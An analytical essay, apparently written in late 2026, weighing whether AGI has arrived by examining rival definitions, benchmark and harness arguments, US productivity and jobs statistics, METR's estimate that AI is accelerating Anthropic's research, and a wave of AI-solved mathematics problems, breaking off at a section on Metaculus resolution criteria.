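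The comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians had already defined exactly the sense in which ENIAC was general. With enough time and storage, it could carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. Language models have no similar guarantee, and a model from 2023 could not match Astra just by running for longer. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly doubts that Turing would have applied his precise notion of a universal computing machine to intelligence.

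Marcus and Davis also objected to reading "general" so literally. They argued that engineers designed the World Wide Web for sharing scientific papers and it turned out to be useful for shopping and nearly everything else, but nobody calls it a general intelligence. The analogy is imperfect, because people do most of the thinking on the Web, while a language model produces its own answers. Their examples of failure are also out of date, such as their 2023 point that a nine-year-old was better than a language model at multiplying five-digit numbers.

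If the history of the word doesn't settle where to draw the line, any choice needs a reason. Todd accepts that breadth and ability are both continuous scales and that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. He chooses the human level because he expects the consequences to change there, when AI stops being a tool and starts to resemble extra workers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig draw the line at systems that can take on tasks their designers never imagined, because they see these as different in kind from systems that can't. Both changes are real, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think theirs had happened by 2023, while Todd thought in early 2026 that his was still to come.

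The engineer Karthik Duraisamy used to complain that AGI was a distraction, but Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, says that "AjoGI" has arrived. The *j* stands for jagged and the *o* for operational, meaning that he looks at what a system does instead of what it "is". He thinks AGI without the *j* isn't far away. So despite the title of his post, he belongs with those who say that unqualified AGI had not arrived by February.

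### Nobody can do everything

Chen and his co-authors argue that machines should be held to the same standard of general intelligence as individual people. A surgeon may be unable to write a sonnet or repair a gearbox, and we still credit her with general intelligence. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence," Chen says, "current LLMs do too." He and his co-authors think many critics compare machines with an imaginary person who combines the best abilities of all experts, rather than with an ordinary person.

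Majumdar reaches a similar point by arguing that humans are not general in any formal sense, because evolution and culture have fitted them to a fairly narrow range of tasks, and that they differ too much from each other for "human level" to be a fixed standard. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, so AGI is here in one sense and not in another.

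Chen and his co-authors did not apply their own standard consistently, as Daniel Story observed on Daily Nous. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They call it anthropocentric bias when critics bring up tasks that involve moving a body, but their own definition already uses humans as the standard. They could exclude bodily skills, as many definitions of AGI do, but they would need a reason other than bias.

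The best reply to their argument is that people can learn new occupations. The surgeon can't repair a gearbox today, but she could probably train as a mechanic. Suppose she can do 1% of all occupations now and could learn any of half of them, while an AI system can do 20% now and could learn only another 1%. The system is more general now, but she is more general if we count what each could learn over her lifetime. Sloan, who thinks AGI is here, makes the same distinction between the "immediate" generality of the big models and the "eventual" generality of a diligent human.

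Chen and his co-authors say that a chess master who needed ten years to get good plays no worse than one who needed a single year. This addresses Bach's complaint that the machines learn inefficiently, but it doesn't address the problem of a system that stops learning once its training ends, because that system will never become a chess master if it isn't one already.

Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* discusses this worry. The interviewer suggested that AGI is somehow connected to continuous learning, and that agents became so useful because they could remember things by writing them down. Brockman replied that whether a system stores its memories inside the model or in a file of notes is a detail, as long as it adapts to what the user needs. He added that notes had worked far better than anyone expected two years earlier. He is right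 that the location shouldn't matter if the result is the same, but it is largely untested whether an agent with notes can learn a new job as a person does.

A similar dispute concerns initiative. Language models mostly act only when asked, and Chen and his co-authors compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted but could still have been intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that this comparison assumes general intelligence doesn't require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, when it might. An employer might agree with Conner, since a worker who never notices what needs doing is less useful.

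### Is doing the task enough?

Several critics of the *Nature* comment would not be persuaded by a list of tasks that AI can do, however long. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, imagines an enormous table containing a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its answers in the table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

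The table is impossible to build, because 26 letters and a space can form about 10^143 different messages of just 100 characters, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. A language model therefore can't be such a table and must produce its answers in some more compact way. Maudlin considers size irrelevant. He argues from language models that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. But he is assuming that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

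Maudlin also argues, more convincingly, that how a machine came about is evidence of whether it is intelligent, and that using this evidence is not prejudice. When a person talks sensibly, we infer intelligence partly because we know that the person has a human brain. He compares this inference with judging fruit by eye in a grocery shop, which is reasonable until we learn that somebody has been making convincing imitations.

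In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people's minds are black boxes, so we have no rival explanation of what they do, but that the statistical prediction of text is a sufficient explanation of what language models do. To establish that a machine had general intelligence, he says, we would need behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully account for. Probably no computer program could meet this standard, because a program's behaviour always follows from its mechanism. Vannacci says he doesn't rule out AGI in principle, but it is hard to see what kind of AGI his standard would allow. He also concedes that a model's complexity makes it difficult to retrace how it reached an answer. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text doesn't explain how it finds a proof, any more than knowing that brains evolved to help their owners survive explains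 how people do algebra.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that in the 1960s, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen. But this doesn't mean the birds could reason flexibly about people. They also cite a more recent study in which language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. The models' and humans' final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

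That is useful evidence, and it shows up in behaviour, so a tester who had included enough doubtful cases would have caught the difference without looking inside anything. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig anticipated this in 2023, when they distinguished critics who say a machine must work in a particular way to count from critics who say machines built the current way will fail at something. They would answer the first group by improving the test until passing it is enough to count, and the second by waiting to see whether the machines fail.

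Some of the predicted failures didn't last. Quattrociocchi and colleagues said that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning and solve open mathematical problems by rapidly recombining existing techniques. By November, Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It had also helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, a well-known subject, though that alone doesn't show whether it did more than recombine known techniques. The group's warning that models do better on tests than in messy real work has held up much better.

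### Who moved the goalposts?

Chess and conversation were once considered marks of intelligence. When machines managed each of them, critics said it hadn't been a good mark after all. People who think AGI has arrived are tired of critics changing the standard, but their opponents accuse them of changing it too. Marcus accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of lowering the bar, and he and his co-authors made the same accusation against Chen in 2026. According to Musser, the field as a whole used to redraw the boundary between machines and people to keep them apart, but the leading AI companies now try to remove it.

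The critics' best defence is that a pass can expose a bad test. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second, and from this people learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence. We can put the reasoning as a formula:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if general) / P(pass if not general)

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a system is general, or odds of 1 to 4. We expect a general system to pass a certain test 90% of the time and a narrow one only 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the chance to about 69%. If we later find out that a narrow program passes 80% of the time, the same result multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, and the chance falls back to about 22%. It is legitimate to lower the estimate in this way, because we have learned that passing the test is weaker evidence of generality than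 we thought.

This defence works only if the critic can explain how a system without general intelligence passed the test. Chess programs win by brute search. Models can pass some professional exams because developers trained them on very similar questions, a problem that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves raise. A human who passes a law exam usually knows a good deal of law that the exam didn't cover, but a model tuned for the exam may not. Chatbots can pass the Turing test because the judges are gullible. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that had some success by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. If the critic's only reason for rejecting a test is that a machine has now passed it, the complaint about goalposts is fair.

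Forrester accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. Marcus helped write Hendrycks's definition, and after Astra he directed people to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage instead. But the tasks are almost a year older than the definition, so he was returning to an earlier standard, though one that requires more than human-level ability.

Sloan proposes judging the models of 2026 by the standard of 2020. He imagines visiting the researchers behind GPT-3 that year with a laptop connected to the 2026 models. He has no doubt that they would call those models AGI, and asks why they don't say so today. Familiarity may be part of the answer. Brockman recalls that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one. They had to pay about 200 people to try ChatGPT before its release and did not expect the public to love it. People who react like this will keep raising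 their standards without noticing.

But the visit in Sloan's thought experiment is short. The researchers of 2020 would see the impressive answers first, and might need weeks of working with the models to find out where they fail. Sloan also suggests that anyone who catches themselves "parsing different flavors of generality" is already looking at AGI. That would rule out distinctions that matter, including his own between immediate and eventual generality.

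### Only the harness is missing

Todd reports that people often respond to the list of things AI can't do by saying that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right software around it. This argument has some support, since better software around a model has turned mediocre scores on ARC-AGI-3 into near-perfect ones without any change to the model. Duraisamy says that the biggest jumps in performance often come from adding planning tools, memory and checking loops around a model, and he objects to calling the result a language model.

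Todd replies that some of the gaps in early 2026 looked to him like gaps in raw skill. Models then still often failed at simple web navigation, for example, though part of his list of gaps is now out of date. He also argues that even if the models had the raw skill, building the harness is a large part of the challenge, and AGI hasn't arrived until someone has built it.

The second reply is right about systems but less obviously right about models. When somebody finds a better harness for an existing model, it is natural to say that the model could have done the work all along, and also that no working system existed until then. Anyone announcing AGI should make clear whether they are dating the model or the system.

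How much of the ability comes from the harness also matters. Someone could write a separate program for each of a thousand jobs and attach them all to a weak model, and the resulting system would do those jobs but fail at a new one. A fair check is to try the same harness on work its builders had never seen.

During 2026, OpenAI's staff painstakingly wrote instructions to show its models how the company likes things done. Brockman says that a number of these now make Astra's work worse, because it finds better approaches by itself, and he compares them to training wheels. This suggests that newer models do for themselves some of what engineers once had to build around them. It also counts against the claim that the models of early 2026 lacked only a harness, since the improvement in this case came from a better model.

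### Does saying yes make AGI sound harmless?

Todd would keep the term "AGI" for systems that could greatly speed up science or take control away from humans. He calls the insistence that AGI is already here "rhetorically deflationary". If people hear that AGI has arrived and see little change, they may ignore warnings about those systems.

Sloan agrees that saying AGI is here would have this effect, and he wants it to. He suspects that the industry profits from a goal that keeps moving, because utopia can always be said to need just a bit more money and electricity. If everyone congratulates the companies on having built AGI, the companies have to answer his next question, "And … ? What now?" He compares AI with the personal computer and the internet, whose inventors largely achieved what they had promised without producing a utopia.

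Siegler fears the opposite effect. He expected headlines about the AGI era to make people think the world was about to change overnight, and to feed a growing backlash against AI. The first week slightly supports Todd and Sloan. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that the market did not react to Huang's announcement. But investors may have doubted Huang, in which case their calm is weak evidence of how people would respond if they believed AGI had arrived.

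These effects are irrelevant to whether the claim is true. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig complain that people confuse what AGI is with what it ought to be, and that fear about jobs and power makes them reluctant to admit that it exists. They would rather directly discuss who benefits and who is harmed. Todd can accept most of this, because his argument is about which meaning of a disputed word is more useful. He can also give his warning without the word, by naming the abilities he worries about. Someone who believes that AGI has arrived or is close can still be worried about it. On the day that Huang celebrated, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

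### What the speakers stand to gain

Huang sells the chips that Astra was trained on, and he promised 400,000 more of them in his post. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares. Sequoia invests in AI companies, though it acknowledges in its essay that its writers are investors with no authority to define AGI technically. Agüera y Arcas works for Google.

People can also benefit from denying that AGI has arrived. Hassabis runs a competitor of OpenAI, and a company that hasn't released the model being hailed as AGI has a reason to say that nobody has reached it yet. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting claims like these. Even OpenAI can gain from playing the term down. Altman said that his staff talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", which gives investors a further goal to fund. Chen and his co-authors think that commercial pressure has raised the bar,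 because companies want perfect reliability and profitability, which nobody requires of an intelligent person.

These interests affect how far we should trust a speaker's word. They matter a great deal for Huang's post, which offered only his word, and much less for the essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, because readers can check its reasoning for themselves, whoever wrote it.

### The previous model, this one or the next

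Brockman made his most careful statement in the Stratechery interview, before Astra's launch. He said that OpenAI was now in the AGI era and that he thought it would cross most people's AGI threshold somewhere around Astra: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". OpenAI had at first expected a single point that everyone would agree on, but he told Fortune (2026) that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces.

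This claim is about a period, so it would be true even if Astra were not AGI, as long as its successor was. It also allows the era to begin before the first AGI system exists, which sounds odd but is how people often date eras. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman's claim as a historical one that would become obvious only in retrospect, and compares it with dating the smartphone era from a first phone that could not do most of what phones do now. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI".

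Brockman's prediction about "most people's threshold" can mean two things. The weaker reading is that a majority will come to say that AGI is here over the course of his three models. The stronger reading is that most people's thresholds lie within those three models. Suppose that, of 100 people with fixed thresholds, 45 think an earlier model already qualified, 10 have thresholds that fall within the three models, and 45 want something better still. The number who say that AGI is here rises from 45 to 55, which satisfies the weaker reading, yet 90 of the 100 would date its arrival to some other time. The stronger reading would require something close to agreement on the date, and Altman has predicted that there will be no such agreement.

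Either reading is more precise than "welcome to the AGI era" because it could turn out to be wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, counts as the next model, the interval has ended, and a survey could ask people whether AGI has arrived. The result would depend on who was asked. Todd reports that only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference and 10% of the public seemed to know what AGI stands for, so most people may have no threshold in mind for what counts as AGI.

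## Do the economy and AI research show that a revolution has started?

Whether an AGI era has started depends on what AI has changed so far, which a survey of how many people believe AGI has arrived could not show. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that large changes will take decades and that no single day will stand out as their beginning. They wrote soon after OpenAI released o3, which Cowen had called AGI.

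### Why AGI may be unlike a bomb test

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded, and because the first bombs had large effects within weeks, on the war and then on relations between states. They think AGI has neither property.

They argue that AGI can't be observed in this way because each kind of definition fails as a test. Some people define AGI by what goes on inside a system, such as whether it understands cause and effect. Researchers have to infer this from behaviour, and developers keep building programs that pass the behavioural tests without the understanding. Other definitions rely on benchmark scores, which encourage companies to build systems that are good at benchmarks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which is closer to what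 Narayanan and Kapoor care about, but they think this definition describes the world rather than a machine. For example, whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. They think people shouldn't and won't, so no system can do the whole job, however capable it is.

They call it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs. This is slightly overstated, since the Remote Labor Index tests systems on real freelance projects, and a client can accept a drawing without reorganising a business. Most jobs, however, are less self-contained than these projects.

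The work covered by the charter's standard also changes as technology improves. When machines take over a task, it gets cheaper, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Machines now do most of the ploughing, spinning and carrying that occupied people in 1800, but nobody concludes that they outperform humans at most valuable work, because the valuable work has changed.

Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise before AI makes much difference to them, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity and computing also took a long time to have large effects, which supports this part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor add that growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable because it lasted so long. They conclude that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

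This follows if AGI means AI that transforms the economy, but not if it means a level of ability, which testers could confirm within months. Some abilities matter long before most businesses have adopted them. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber capabilities when it released the model, because an attacker can exploit a weakness without first retraining staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about AI research. They want early warning systems for a sudden jump in AI's effects, which might happen if AI systems could speed up the development of their successors without limit. An AI company can use a new model in its research on the day training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it, and a better model then helps to build the next one. Even if AI research sped up this way, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to spread through the rest of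 the economy at human speed. Both they and people who expect an explosion should therefore look for the first signs in AI research, though the two sides disagree about how soon the economy would follow.

### Who uses AI, and what they get from it

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is rising gradually and is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

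These figures are compatible because the first is a share of businesses, so a florist counts as much as a bank with 100,000 staff, and because people can use a chatbot at work that their employer never bought. Both figures are far above the 1% that Jovanovic and Rousseau used to date the start of the electrical era, though very little use is enough to count as a user of AI. Daily use is still far below the halfway point after which David expected the largest effect on productivity growth.

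McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no higher than before. But profits are a poor guide to whether AI is useful. If every accountancy firm in a town adopts the same software and finishes tax returns in half the time, competition may force them all to cut their fees. Their customers would benefit even if the firms' profits stayed the same.

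The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap is mostly due to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

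The report names AI as a possible cause, but the decline began a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when AI could do very little office work unsupervised. Interest rates had also risen sharply by then, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on the trend it is measured against. If white-collar employment had stayed level since April 2023, the gap would still be 800,000. AI may explain more of the recent shortfall than of the early part. Researchers could test this by comparing hiring in occupations where AI does much of the work with hiring in those where it does little.

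### A very good quarter

Productivity, or output per hour, in American businesses other than farms rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at the same rate, while hours worked did not increase. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in the whole economy at 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. Mutikani points out in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) that higher productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while the economy was growing so fast.

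Growth at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter could be the start of an AI boom, or just a good quarter. An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow in a year if every quarter were like this one, so it exaggerates anything unusual about those three months. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows that quarterly growth is erratic, rising from 0.1% at the start of 2025 to 4% in the next quarter and falling back to 0.2% by the end of the year.

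The estimates also change. In early November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, and a month later it raised that figure by 1.3 percentage points. The revision was larger than the productivity recovery of the late 1990s, when annual growth in output per hour rose by about 0.9 points.

Productivity growth is less striking over longer periods. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, revised up from the 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

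The AI boom could also affect these figures in ways that are poor evidence of how useful AI is. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it well. But the hidden investment behind the J-curve could be holding measured productivity down.

### How long a change takes to show

A simple calculation shows how much we should expect to learn from growth figures. Suppose that yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ, and that the average then rises by Δ. After n years, the standard error of the new average is σ/√n. The rise equals two standard errors, a common rule of thumb for telling a change from chance, when:

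n = (2σ/Δ)²

If growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points around its average, the waiting times are:

| Rise in average yearly growth | Years until it equals two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 |
| 1 point | 9 |
| 2 points | A little over 2 |
| 8 points | Less than 1 |

Halving the size of a change in growth quadruples the time needed to detect it. A rise of 1 percentage point would be a great achievement for a rich country, since after nine years people would be about 9% better off than otherwise, but economists might argue throughout those years about whether growth had risen. A rise of 8 points would take an economy from 2% growth to 10%, the rate Narayanan and Kapoor mention when they ask whether AGI could make growth much faster. Hardly anyone would need statistics to notice that rise, since the first year's figure would be more than five standard deviations above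 the old average.

Nine years is also optimistic. Even if average growth has risen by 1 point, the measured rise may by chance be larger or smaller, so after nine years it has only about an even chance of passing the two-standard-error mark. For an 80% chance, the wait is about 18 years. The formula also assumes that we know the old average exactly. If we have to estimate it from the 12 years of the previous business cycle, the wait for an even chance grows from 9 years to 36.

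Actual productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.8 points higher than in the previous cycle. Under the same assumption about variation, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points, so chance could easily produce an improvement of this size.

The statistics are therefore good evidence that an economic explosion has not already started, but almost no evidence against a change on the scale of the first Industrial Revolution. With modern statistics and the variation assumed here, the 0.76-point rise that Crafts and Mills found in Britain after 1822 would take about 16 years to detect.

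### Nordhaus's tests

Growth is a late sign, so the economist William Nordhaus looked for changes that should come before it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he defined a singularity as the point when computing and AI push economic growth above 20% a year, and worked out two routes to it.

The first route runs through what people buy. If the information sector makes up a share s of the economy, total growth is roughly:

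growth = s × growth of the information sector + (1 − s) × growth of everything else

Suppose the information sector grows by 10% a year and the rest of the economy by 1.5%. When information makes up 5% of the economy, total growth is 1.9%. If its share reached 50%, total growth would be almost 6%, even though neither part had sped up. The test is therefore whether information's share is rising. Higher productivity doesn't guarantee that it will. As farms became more productive, food became cheaper, and people in rich countries now spend a much smaller part of their income on it. If the same happens to information, growth will increasingly depend on whatever AI can't improve. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point when they say that the weakest sector will hold back the rest.

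AI companies' revenue also shows, on a smaller scale, how a total can grow faster each year while its parts grow at steady rates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if one company earns $80 million and grows 3.5-fold each year, and another earns $20 million and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second. Todd asks whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it earned most of the total.

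Nordhaus's second route to a singularity is through production. If machines can easily replace workers, then as computing gets cheaper, firms will buy more of it, and the owners of machines will receive a growing share of income. Since machines can make more machines, growth can keep speeding up. Early signs would include faster productivity growth, more capital for each unit of output, and a rising share of income for capital. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Capital's share had been rising, but so slowly that a singularity still looked many decades away.

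The December figures show that workers' pay made up 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947, so this test points more clearly towards a singularity than before. Productivity growth since 2019 is barely above its long-run average, so the productivity test still doesn't point towards one. Pay growth doesn't fit the theory either. In Nordhaus's model, workers end up with a smaller share of a rapidly growing total and their wages rise quickly, but real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the past year.

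A labour share can fall for reasons other than automation. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7% over the year, which could reflect machines replacing workers, strong demand or weak competition. The evidence for automation would be stronger if the labour share fell most in the industries that use AI most.

### Has AI research sped up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest so far to the early warning system that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

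Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

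*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

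Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's internal data matter because they cover unreleased models, which show that progress continued at a faster rate after the jump at the announcement of Claude Mythos. The released models alone could be explained by a single jump at that point, with progress before and after it at the old rate. Such a jump would bring later models forward by some months but wouldn't make progress any faster.

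If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. She works at METR but was not on the team. Her reasoning has three steps:

- Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, better methods have to contribute three, so progress in methods must triple.
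- Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, and tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much work from researchers.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to sustain the faster pace.

Cotra estimates a speed-up of about tenfold for researchers, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff say the company's internal models speed them up about twelvefold. Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, tripling progress in methods would take about five times as much work rather than nine.

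The calculation gives some support to both sides. A tenfold speed-up in human work would be extraordinary, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But if ten times as much work only doubles the pace of research, limited computing power and the growing difficulty of the problems are already holding it back a great deal, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

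Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one unusually good model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in The News International, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu had called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

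Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models, or talking up the company's products. But both statements could be true of the same period. If research gets harder every year, AI could be doing a large and growing part of the work and still only keep progress on its old trend. An observer who measured AI's contribution would then see a revolution, even though the models were improving no faster than before.

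Even if Anthropic's speed-up is real, it may not be typical of the industry. It also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers, and METR had found that models still lacked judgment on less well-defined work. Progress also has no natural unit, so an index that gives equal points to improvements of unequal difficulty can start rising twice as fast without research going twice as fast.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

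Progress in mathematics can be measured without an index of this kind, because a problem is either open or solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem of all.

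The largest single batch came from OpenAI, which released results on 372 open problems in October after trying about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech et al. very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

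AI does more than find counterexamples by searching through huge numbers of cases until a conjecture fails. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the top 300 problems on djbinder's list, they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Another objection is that the models apply known tricks, but mathematicians also make much of their progress by carrying a technique into a field where nobody expected it to work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions. He was stunned because the two problems were very far apart, and he called the solutions deeply creative.

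This wave is much faster than the normal pace of mathematics. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia up to 2020 and found that they had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve one problem from a list of 100 about every 17 months. AI Impacts warns of several biases in its list, but djbinder's count gives a similar pace, less than one a year between 1992 and 2025. Thirty-two in six months is at least 70 times that pace. Even if half of the 32 did not belong on the list, the rate would still be 35 times as high.

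In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical uses for the October results. He doesn't expect anyone to deploy one new algorithm, a very slightly faster Fourier transform, any time soon. He thinks people who harp on the lack of practical uses misunderstand mathematics, and he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find new things to do with them, some of them practical. But understanding 372 papers takes people a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed that producing new findings is not the bottleneck in science. In mathematics that now looks right, unless AI also takes over understanding and applying the findings.

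### Which of these is a structural break?

The evidence for a structural break is much stronger in some series than in others:

| Series | Earlier behaviour | Latest behaviour | Structural break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to the 100 most-discussed open problems | At most 4 in a year | 32 in six months | Yes |
| Progress of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks | Steady from March 2024 to October 2025 | About 1.9 times as fast | Probably |
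| Progress of all developers' models, by the same method | Steady over the same period | About 1.4 times as fast | Possibly |
| Google DeepMind's capability index | Steady | Still steady in October 2026 | No |
| American white-collar jobs | Pre-pandemic trend | 1.5 million below trend | Probably, but from 2023 and with a disputed cause |
| Companies reporting an effect of AI on profits | 37% | 37% | No |
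| American output per hour | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, 2.2% since 1947 | 2.3% a year since 2019 | None that we could detect yet |

The two clearest changes caused by AI are in research, as people who expect self-improving AI would predict. The economic figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow diffusion, but they would look the same now if an explosion were coming in 2028. Growth figures will distinguish between the two views once faster research has continued for a few years. If faster research has raised growth by several percentage points by then, the change will be obvious within a year or two. If growth is still about 2%, the case for an explosion will be much weaker, though a slower revolution could still be under way.

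The break in mathematics is less certain to last. AI may have permanently raised the rate at which people can solve hard problems, or the models may be working through a backlog of problems that happened to suit them, and the rest will be much harder. OpenAI had no result to report on about nine-tenths of the problems its models tried in October. At the pace of the past six months, the 68 problems left on djbinder's list would be solved in about thirteen months.

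## How do forecasters decide that a prediction of AGI has come true?

Forecasters try, by writing resolution criteria in advance, to prevent arguments over whether a prediction has come true. The best-known criteria for AGI belong to two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single estimate. The questions are when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and when the first "general" one will. Metaculus had not resolved the first question when it was last checked, sometime between July and October 2026, or the second when it was last checked, after 10 November.

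### Four conditions, one of them an Atari game

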